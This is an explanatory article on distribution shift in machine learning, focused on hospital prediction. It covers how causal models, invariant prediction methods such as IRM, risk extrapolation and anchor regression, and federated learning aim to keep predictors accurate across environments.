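# Causal models and federated learning as ways to make AI decisions more robust

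## What distribution shift, causal models and federated learning are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learned from and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why models that do well in testing do badly afterwards. Two lines of research may offer some protection. One bases predictions and decisions on causal models, which describe how variables affect each other as well as how they are correlated. The other, federated learning, trains one model on data that stay with many separate holders, so the model learns from more varied cases than a single holder could supply.

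Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model to predict which patients will die during their stay and to help doctors choose a treatment. Their patients differ, since one hospital serves a young city district and another takes in many people from nursing homes. The hospitals are also not allowed to copy their records into a shared database. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case, a model built to predict death within the next two weeks using data from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. In that case, however, a research network had approval to bring the records together.

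### How the data can differ

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools the available records and adjusts the model to minimise its average error on them. This works if future patients come from the same distribution as past ones, meaning that each combination of age, test results and outcome turns up about as often as before. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domain Generalization* that real data seldom meet this condition. In their example, a model trained on black and white images of handwritten digits loses much of its accuracy on coloured ones, even though the shapes are the same. In this literature, an environment is a setting, such as a hospital, region or year, whose data follow a single distribution.

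Let X be the patient data given to the model and Y the outcome it predicts, here death. In covariate shift, P(X) differs between environments while P(Y | X), the risk for a patient with given characteristics, stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives examples from eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. Hospital 443 tends to have younger patients and more African American patients, while hospital 283 skews older. Covariate shift can still make a model's predictions worse. If its training data included few 85-year-olds, its estimates for them may be poor even though the true relation between X and Y has not changed.

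The frequency of the target can change too. In label shift, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines it, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, patients who die look the way they do elsewhere, but a larger or smaller share of patients die. This also changes each patient's risk. Suppose that 80% of the patients who die had a certain finding on admission, as did 20% of the survivors. A patient with the finding has a 31% risk of death where one patient in ten dies, but a 17% risk where one in twenty dies.

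Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that patients with the same recorded data fare differently in different places. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two sources of it: medical centres differ in their standards of care and in how common some unrecorded factor, such as a genetic alteration, is among their patients.

These categories describe a shift but not its cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model fails at a second hospital, where investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution. They try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble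 the new ones, but it barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy was to calibrate the readings. Butler and colleagues add that several kinds of shift usually occur together in health care.

The harm from distribution shift varies. Subasri and colleagues found that models stayed accurate when moved from academic to community hospitals, but not when moved the other way. For patients aged 65 and over, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The researchers detected no shift when two of the hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage, but changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did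 produce shifts and lowered accuracy for several groups of patients. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more on a similar scale.

### Causal graphs and interventions

The sepsis story turns on how the data came about, and a causal graph is a way of writing that down. It is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A much simplified graph for the hospitals might have five variables and these arrows:

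- age → severity of illness
- severity → lactate (a substance that doctors measure in the blood)
- severity → drug
- severity → death
- drug → death

The causal parents of death are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, here severity and the drug. Age affects death only through severity. The graph has no arrow from lactate to death, which implies that lowering a patient's lactate without changing the severity of the illness would not reduce the risk of death, although lactate could still be an excellent predictor of it.

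Severity is a confounder because it affects both whether a patient gets the drug and whether they die, so the two would be correlated even if the drug had no effect. If nobody recorded severity, it is a hidden confounder.

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the standard notation do(X = x) for forcing X to take the value x. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among patients who happened to have X = x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if someone imposed X = x on every patient. The two can differ when X and Y have a common cause that the analysis leaves out (*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, 2025).

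The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a toy example in which being overweight is strongly associated with heart disease but does not cause it. Half of a population exercises, and exercise prevents both conditions. Among the rest, one person in three becomes overweight and, independently, one in three develops heart disease. Everyone who is overweight is therefore a non-exerciser, so the probability of heart disease given overweight is 1/3. But if an intervention made everyone overweight, the probability of heart disease across the population would remain 1/6.

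In the hospital example the two quantities can even point in opposite directions. Take 1,000 patients (the numbers are invented), half of them severely ill, at a hospital where doctors mostly keep the drug for severe cases:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
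| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

A model that sees only the drug will learn that treated patients die more often, 25% against 16%. As a prediction this is correct. As advice it is terrible, because the drug lowers the death rate among severe and mild cases alike. To estimate the effect of the drug, one takes the death rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is in the whole population:

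P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Z is severity, the only parent of the drug. If everyone were treated, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% of patients would die, compared with 25% if nobody were treated. If severity were a hidden confounder, meaning one that was not recorded, we could not do this calculation.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) discusses a 1997 model that predicts death from pneumonia. In the data, patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals were more likely to admit them straight to intensive care. If a doctor sent an asthmatic patient home because the model predicted a low risk, the patient would lose the care that had made the risk low. Sending the patient home is an intervention, and the model had learned only what happens under usual care.

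Confounding also produces distribution shift. Imagine a second hospital with the same mix of patients, where doctors give the drug to half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. There, 17.5% of treated patients die, compared with 25% of untreated patients. The illness and the drug are the same, but the association that a model learned at the first hospital is reversed. An association that helps in training but fails or reverses elsewhere is a spurious correlation. The death rates within each level of severity are the same at both hospitals, which is roughly what researchers mean when they say that causes stay stable where correlations do not. Butler and colleagues describe the same pattern in dementia: a prescription for the drug donepezil indicates advanced disease at a clinic that prescribes it late, but much less so at one that prescribes it at the first signs.

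### Training without pooling the records

One hospital may have too few patients to train a model well, and a causal graph does not add any. Subasri and colleagues found that training on data from all seven Toronto hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average, at both academic and community hospitals. Elsewhere, hospitals often cannot pool their data this way. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles: one party has to pay for computing and storage, the institutions must sign many agreements, and the central database becomes a single point of failure for security.

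Federated learning trains a shared model while leaving the records where they are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round of training. A server chooses which clients will take part and sends them the current model and a training program. A client is anyone who holds data and can compute on them, and a client that is an institution is often called a site. Each client runs the program on its own records to work out how the model should change, then returns that change, called an update. The server combines the updates, most commonly by averaging them, and applies the result to the shared model. Then it starts another round. With phones as clients, a model may need 500 to 10,000 rounds, each with 50 to 5,000 devices. A federation of institutions usually has between 2 and 100 clients.

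Governments have begun to build federated learning systems. Taiwan's health ministry has launched a platform that links 16 hospitals, according to the Chinese-language news report *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能* (聯合新聞網). The records stay in each hospital, and only trained parameters go to the ministry's server. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is also testing a federated model, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

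Federated learning resembles training spread over a thousand machines in a company's datacentre, but there the company owns all the data. It can shuffle the records so that every machine gets a representative sample, and any machine can read any part of the data. In the hospital federation, one client holds all the nursing-home patients' records, and the server can neither see nor move them.

Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each client trains its own copy of the model and then averages it with the copies of a few neighbours. No single current model exists at any moment, though a well-designed exchange gradually brings the copies into agreement. Removing the server is appealing because a server can become a bottleneck, can fail, and needs everyone's trust. However, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that peer-to-peer training reaches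 a good model more slowly and needs more complicated communication. Avent and colleagues observe that somebody still has to decide which model to train and find out why when it goes wrong. They define federated learning as requiring a coordinating server, while Li and colleagues count peer-to-peer training as a variety of it.

### Three things that "robust" can mean

Writers on causal models generally call a predictor robust if it stays accurate when the data shift. Li and colleagues instead use robustness to mean a system's ability to work reliably when some participants are malicious and may send false updates. When Avent and colleagues say that peer-to-peer algorithms should be robust, they mean robust to clients dropping out and messages going missing. Dropouts are routine with phones, of which 5% or more may fail in any round, and a server can go ahead without late ones.

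A federation can have one of these properties and lack the others. The hospitals might train without trouble through a week of broken connections and still produce a model that fails at the next hospital to join. The properties can also conflict, since a server that discards unusual updates to guard against sabotage may also discard a legitimate update from the hospital with the most unusual patients.

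### The two claims

The argument for causal models is that predictions and decisions based on causes will remain reliable under shifts that make ordinarily trained models fail. The strong form of this claim is that causal knowledge is indispensable. Richens and Everitt proved, under stated assumptions, that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process behind the data. Butler and colleagues cite them in calling causal reasoning necessary for robust generalisation. They are more cautious about practice, writing that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete and that unstable relationships can still be useful for prediction.

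Proponents of federated learning claim that training across many data holders gives a more accurate and more widely usable model while the records stay private. The Taiwanese ministry makes this case for its platform, arguing that models from a single medical centre often do worse at hospitals of another size or region, and that training across all levels of hospital should reduce the bias. Ellrott and colleagues agree that larger samples can help, but they warn that federated learning is "not a privacy panacea", and that differences between sites can cancel the gain, so adding hospitals may not improve the model. Federated training aims to minimise the average error over the participating hospitals, much as ordinary training does over pooled records. So if every hospital reserves the drug for its sickest patients, and none records how sick they were, the shared model will associate the drug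 with death just as a model from a single hospital would.

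## Why a predictor built on causes can survive a shift

The association between treatment and death reversed between the two hospitals in the drug example, while the death rates at each level of severity stayed the same. A causal graph explains this by splitting the data's distribution into parts that can change separately. Restricting a predictor to causes can keep it stable when other parts change, but it also gives up information that ordinary training would use.

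### One mechanism per variable

The joint distribution of a set of variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. If the causal graph has no cycles and no hidden confounders, this distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

For the simplified hospital graph the factors are:

P(age) × P(severity | age) × P(lactate | severity) × P(drug | severity) × P(death | severity, drug)

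Each factor describes a mechanism, the process that sets one variable. P(drug | severity) describes how doctors prescribe, and P(death | severity, drug) describes what the illness and the treatment do to a patient. The same distribution also factors in other ways, for instance starting from death and working back to age. The causal version differs from these because of an assumption about the world, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change any of the others (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*).

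An intervention replaces some of the factors and leaves the rest unchanged. The second hospital differs from the first only in P(drug | severity), so P(death | severity, drug) stays the same, and a model that uses both parents of death gives the right risks at either hospital. A model that uses only the drug learns P(death | drug), which is an average of the death rates for severe and mild cases, weighted by the share of treated patients who are severe, rather than one of the factors. That share is 80% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so the death rate among treated patients falls from 25% to 17.5%.

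*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the general argument. Bühlmann assumes that Y = f(parents of Y, N), where N is noise independent of the parents, and that f and the distribution of N are the same in every environment. For any given values of the parents, the distribution of Y then depends only on f and the distribution of N, so P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in every environment, however much the distribution of the parents changes. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, but it is hard to know whether the assumptions hold.

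A model's accuracy can change even when the relation it relies on stays the same. In the hospital example, 30% of treated severe patients die, compared with 5% of treated mild ones, so the outcome of a severe case is harder to predict. Even a correct model will therefore make larger errors on average at a hospital with a higher share of severe cases.

The idea is much older than machine learning. Bühlmann traces it to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, and other statisticians cite Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits Haavelmo with first recognising that economic models could guide policy, and says the modern mathematics of causation grew out of that insight.

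*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to machine learning. It considered the simplest case, one cause and one effect with no hidden confounder, and assumed that P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause). A change in one then gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The paper's example is splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins the working copy of a gene. The basic splicing machinery may be much the same in different species even though their genomes differ, so a causal model of splicing might carry over from one species to another.

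### The worst-case theorem

The formal guarantee concerns the largest error a predictor can make. Take a linear causal model with inputs X and target Y, and let 𝓕 be the set of all distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce, with no limit on their strength. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, state the result as:

b_causal = argmin_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

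Here b is a list of weights, one for each input. For any choice of weights, a hypothetical opponent picks the intervention that makes the mean squared error as large as possible. The weights that minimize this worst-case error are the causal coefficients, which are zero for every input that is not a parent of Y. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this result that does not mention causes. It applies to any subset of the inputs whose relation to Y is the same in every environment, and the parents of Y are one such subset.

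A small example shows what the guarantee is worth. Let X and two noise terms, N₁ and N₂, be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + N₁

Z = bY + N₂

X causes Y, and Y causes Z. Only b differs between environments, and b = 1 in training. With that value, X and Z are equally good guides to Y, so ordinary training gives them equal weight. The resulting predictor is X/2 + Z/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor is X alone, with an error of 1.

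When b changes, the causal predictor's error stays at 1, because Y − X is always N₁. The error of the other predictor follows by substitution:

Y − X/2 − Z/2 = ((1 − b)/2)X + (1 − b/2)N₁ − N₂/2

X, N₁ and N₂ are independent and each have variance 1, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, 1.5 − 1.5b + b²/2. The last column of the table gives the error, 1/(1 + b²), of a predictor retrained on plenty of data from the new environment.

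| b | X/2 + Z/2 | X alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

At b = −1, the unstable input Z is as informative as it was in training, but the old predictor gives it the wrong sign, so the predictor's error rises sevenfold. But the causal predictor has a lower error than the old one only when b is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62, and a shift to b = 1.5 improves the old predictor. Someone confident that b will stay between 0.5 and 1.5 would do better to use both inputs, since the worst error in that range is 0.875, which is still below the causal predictor's.

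The causal predictor becomes the safest choice if b might be 0. When b is 0, Z is pure noise and no predictor can get its error below 1, while predicting from X alone gives an error of exactly 1 whatever the value of b. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves general results of this kind for models with hidden confounders. The causal function has the smallest possible worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions makes the inputs independent of the confounders. In linear models, the same holds if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

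Protecting against the worst case therefore reduces accuracy under mild shifts, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues think this loss is often too great, because real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large. They propose protecting against shifts only up to a chosen size, which requires a good guess about that size. Christiansen and colleagues showed that a predictor designed for one set of shifts can do worse than the causal one when the real shifts fall outside that set. For example, a predictor designed for b between 0.5 and 1.5 would do worse than the causal one at b = −1.

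The average error may matter more than the worst-case error. If b varies around 1 with variance v, the average error of X/2 + Z/2 is 0.5 + 0.5v, so the causal predictor does better on average only if v is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model of the same form, with training data pooled from several environments. When b averages zero, the pooled predictor never beats the causal one on average over new environments, but if b's average is not zero, the causal predictor is guaranteed to have an advantage only if b varies enough.

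### Effects that are safe to use

Inputs other than causes can also be stable. Suppose the example had a second effect, W = Y + noise of variance 1, and the way W responds to Y never changed. The predictor X/2 + W/2 would have an error of 0.5 for any value of b, half that of the causal predictor.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a set of inputs called the stable blanket. It contains the parents of Y, some of Y's direct effects, and the other parents of those effects. A direct effect is included only if it is neither a target of intervention nor downstream of an effect that is. They proved that the best predictor using the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the best one using the parents alone, in every environment that the interventions can produce. In their simulations, a predictor using all the variables did well under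 weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions grew stronger, while the stable blanket's error stayed low.

The people a model assesses may cause the shift themselves. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets premiums using a car's safety features and colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Customers who add safety features lower both their premium and their risk, but they can also lower the premium alone by choosing a different colour, unless the model ignores colour.

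Too much caution about unstable inputs can also make predictions worse. In one of Kühne and colleagues' counterexamples, Y is a coin flip and a second variable copies it. A third variable, which people can manipulate, determines whether the copy is perfect or has a small error rate. Because the copy is downstream of a manipulable variable, the stable blanket excludes it. That leaves no inputs, so the blanket's predictor always gives a probability of one half, for a mean squared error of 0.25. If the copying error rate is 10%, a predictor that uses the copy has an error of at most 0.09 under every manipulation.

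### Conditions for the guarantee

The data must include the parents of Y, except any that are independent of the recorded parents and have a distribution that never changes, because those become part of the noise. Omitting severity does more harm because severity also affects who gets the drug. Bühlmann calls such hidden confounding perhaps the most prominent way the assumptions can fail. Christiansen and colleagues' result still applies to the causal function in that case, but ordinary regression no longer recovers that function. One way to recover it is to use an instrument, a variable that affects the input and is related to the target only through that input.

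A parent can also be hidden when the data contain only a measurement of it. In the earlier sepsis example, the parent of the outcome is the patient's condition, but the model's input is only a monitor's reading of that condition.

The mechanism that produces Y must also stay the same. If hospitals differ in their standards of care, no choice among the recorded inputs will correct for the difference. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that data from several training environments can show whether a relation was the same in all of them, but not that it will hold in the next one. They doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about unseen environments without some assumption about what stays the same.

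Finally, the shift must be one that interventions on the other variables could produce. A difference in how records were selected may not qualify. Suppose a registry includes every treated severe patient who died but only half of those who survived. The recorded death rate for these patients would be 46% instead of 30%, although no mechanism in the hospital has changed.

Even when all of this holds, a model can still do badly on cases that were rare in training, like the 85-year-olds in the example of covariate shift. Christiansen and colleagues show that a guarantee beyond the range of the training data requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function, such as that it continues in a straight line. Experiments on real data are needed to find out how often such data meet these conditions.

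### When the target causes the features

In many prediction problems, the goal is to infer a cause from its effects. A doctor or a model, for example, infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and give handwriting recognition as another example, because the intention to write a 7 causes the image that a program has to recognise.

Using only the parents of Y does not help when Y causes all the recorded features. Y then has no parents among them, so the causal predictor must give every patient the same answer. Jiang and Veitch (2022) call such a predictor vacuous in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*.

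The principle of independent mechanisms still helps, because the stable part is now P(X | Y), the way the disease produces symptoms. If only the frequency of the disease changes, from P(Y) to P′(Y), Bayes' rule gives the new prediction:

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / Σ_y P(X | y) P′(y)

This is the calculation behind the earlier example of label shift. A new hospital can make the correction before it has diagnosed anyone. If a symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without the disease, and a share p of the hospital's patients have the disease, then a share 0.2 + 0.6p of its patients will have the symptom. So if 23% of patients have the symptom, p must be 5%. The correction fails if the disease's symptoms change, for example because a new strain of a virus produces different ones.

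Jiang and Veitch instead keep the causal structure fixed and let only the distribution of a hidden common cause vary. This changes how strongly the label Y correlates with some unstable factor, such as the background of a photograph. It allows far fewer shifts than arbitrary interventions on everything except Y, so a predictor can safely use effects of Y as long as it avoids the parts of the features that the unstable factor influences.

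The direction of causation also affects whether unlabelled data (records with the features X but not the target Y) are useful. Such records improve the estimate of P(X). Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the extra records are useless for learning it, but that they may help if Y causes X. The researchers found support for this pattern in the results of three earlier studies.

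### Whether causal models adapt faster

A model that fails after a shift can often recover by training on some data from the new environment. If mechanisms are independent, a causal model should need less of this data. When a hospital changes its prescribing policy, for example, a model with a separate part for each mechanism has to relearn only P(drug | severity). In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and others conjectured that the candidate model with the true causal structure adapts fastest.

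*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol et al., 2021) tested this on two variables, a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), while the anticausal model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both start out fitting the old distribution perfectly, then update on new samples one at a time.

If the intervention changes X, the causal model has to adjust K parameters and the anticausal model K² + K. With 20 values, that is 20 parameters against 420. The count alone proves little, because standard bounds on the speed of this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. But Le Priol and colleagues proved that the square of this distance is at least K times greater for the anticausal model, so the conjecture holds up well in this case.

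The causal model can lose its advantage when an intervention sets the effect, Y, without regard to the cause, X. The model must then replace its whole table for P(Y | X), and it starts closer to the new parameters than the anticausal model does only if the new distribution of Y is close enough to a point that depends on the old data. In simulations with 20 values and one method of generating the starting distributions, the causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's lead was larger, so it was still faster on a balanced mixture of the two. With a second method, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect.

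Scherrer and colleagues compared larger models, with 10 or 20 variables, on synthetic data without hidden confounders. Models with a separate module for each variable, where each module used only that variable's causal parents as inputs, adapted better than the alternatives when data were scarce. The advantage was greater when the causal graph had few arrows. The researchers specified the causal variables in advance and also gave some of the models the correct graph. A hospital would usually have to study its own records, or compare them with those of other hospitals, to work out which relations are stable.

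## Learning predictors that hold across several environments

Using the causes of a target as inputs requires knowing what the causes are, and often nobody does. But if records come from several labelled environments, such as different hospitals or years, the differences between them provide some of the missing information. A relation that is the same in every environment may be causal, or at least stable, while one that changes is risky to rely on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that ordinary training discards this information by pooling and shuffling the data.

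In the example from the last section, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and only b, the strength of Y's effect on Z, differs between environments.

### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method that goes through every subset S of the inputs. For each subset, it tests whether Y has the same linear relation to those inputs, with the same noise, in every environment. A quick version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method's answer is the set of inputs that appear in every subset that passes:

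Ŝ = ⋂ {S : the test does not reject S}

If no intervention acts on Y itself and there is no hidden confounding of Y, the parents of Y are one of the invariant subsets. A test at level α rejects them with probability at most α. If it accepts them, the intersection of all accepted subsets can contain only parents of Y. So with probability at least 1 − α, every input that the method returns is a direct cause of Y. The analyst does not need to know which variables differ between environments, or why.

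However, the method often returns very few variables. Suppose the two environments have b = 1 and b = 2. The subsets {Z} and {X, Z} fail because their regression coefficients change, and {X} passes. The empty set also passes, because Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the intersection of the passing subsets is empty. If the variance of X also differed between environments, the variance of Y would too, so the empty set would fail and the method would return X. With only one environment, the method can never identify a cause.

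Testing every subset also becomes slow, since 20 inputs have over a million subsets. The inputs have to be variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out the pixels of a photograph.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images and with neural networks. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the best weight to put on the colour green differs between the two. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the best weights are the same everywhere:

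minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

Here Φ turns the raw input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. This is hard to compute because checking each constraint means solving another training problem. The researchers therefore trained a simpler objective, which they call IRMv1:

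minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises a nonzero derivative.

In the small example, X/2 + Z/2 is the best predictor at b = 1. At b = 2, multiplying its predictions by 0.71 would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.21, so the predictor receives a penalty. Rescaling does not improve the predictor X at any value of b.

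### The coloured-digits experiment

In 2019, the main evidence for the method, apart from simulations with linear models, was an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

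| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and did far worse than random guessing when the correlation between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimisation performed almost as well as a model trained without colour. The experiment shows that the method can work, but the problem was designed to have one obvious spurious feature, whose correlation with the label differed in strength between the training environments.

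The result was also sensitive to the training settings. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, reports test accuracy above 60% only after trying many settings, and says that training could be unstable. When the penalty was too heavy, the model gave the same output for every image. A model that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, since rescaling zero changes nothing.

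### Risk extrapolation

A model that uses only colour has an error rate of 20% in the first training environment and 10% in the second. Continuing along the same line to the test environment, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, gives an error rate of 90%. A model with equal error rates in the two training environments would have a flat line. This is the idea behind risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, implement most simply by penalising the variance of the errors:

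minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Here m is the number of training environments, and β (unrelated to the b in the small example) sets the strength of the penalty.

On the coloured digits, this method reached a test accuracy of 68.7%. However, the researchers note that some results in their comparison came from tuning on the test environment, which nobody can do in practice. In a benchmark version of the task, risk extrapolation, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training all scored about 52% when they chose settings using only held-out data from the training environments. This is not surprising, because a model that uses colour scores better on data from those environments.

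A predictor can have the same error in every training environment without being invariant. With training environments b = 1 and b = 2, the predictor X/2 + Z/2 has an error of 0.5 in both. Risk extrapolation with a very heavy penalty would produce this predictor, even though it uses Z. Its error is a quadratic function of b, which can take the same value at two values of b but not at three, so a third environment would rule it out. Krueger and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that, in linear models, equal errors identify the causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on each input.

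Their proof also assumes that Y is equally predictable for all inputs. The hospital example violates this, since even a correct model makes larger errors where more patients are severely ill. Risk extrapolation would penalise the model for those larger errors. In the researchers' own simulations, risk extrapolation did poorly when the amount of noise varied, while invariant risk minimisation succeeded.

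Risk extrapolation did better than invariant risk minimisation on versions of the coloured digits in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between training environments. But when the mix was very uneven, both methods struggled. Across 340 random settings for each version, invariant risk minimisation never beat chance, and risk extrapolation did so in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) later changed the penalty slightly to give risk extrapolation a firmer theoretical basis.

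### Anchor regression

The last section mentioned that Rothenhäusler and colleagues wanted protection against shifts of limited size. Their method, anchor regression, uses an anchor A, a variable that no other variable in the model affects, such as a label for the hospital or year. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error for a list of weights b, and let P_A r be the part of r that a linear regression on A can predict. If A labels the environments, P_A r is just the average error in each one, with its sign. The method then chooses

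b^γ = argmin_b E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on removing differences between the environments' average errors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in linear models, the quantity being minimised equals the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused during training and up to √γ times as large.

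In one of their examples, a hidden confounder H affects both X and Y, and A is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1, as does H. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because X also carries information about H. Setting γ = 5 gives 1.29. If an intervention then replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared errors work out as follows:

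| Shift t | γ = 1 (ordinary) | γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

As γ grows without limit, the weight on X approaches the causal coefficient, because A is a valid instrument in this example, affecting Y only through X. If the anchor also affects Y directly, or affects the hidden confounder, the limit need not be the causal coefficient, although the worst-case guarantee still holds. The causal coefficient may not be the best choice then. In another example from the paper, where the shift acts on the hidden confounder, it did worse than ordinary regression at every shift strength plotted.

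Another weakness of using the environment label as the anchor is that the method then reacts only to differences in averages. In the example where only b varies, all the variables average zero in every environment, so anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression whatever the value of γ. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also describes a case in which anchor regression on the environment label never reaches the causal coefficients. The paper's alternative, causal regularisation, treats the environments as separate datasets instead of encoding them in one variable.

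### How many environments are needed

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in linear models, a predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all environments. The number of environments required grows with the number of inputs, but two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method succeeds in a simple model of classification. Some features have a stable relation to the label, while the relation for d others varies by environment. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features and there are more than d training environments, the method finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses unstable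 features generally satisfies the constraint with a lower training error, so the method selects it, even with unlimited data from each environment.

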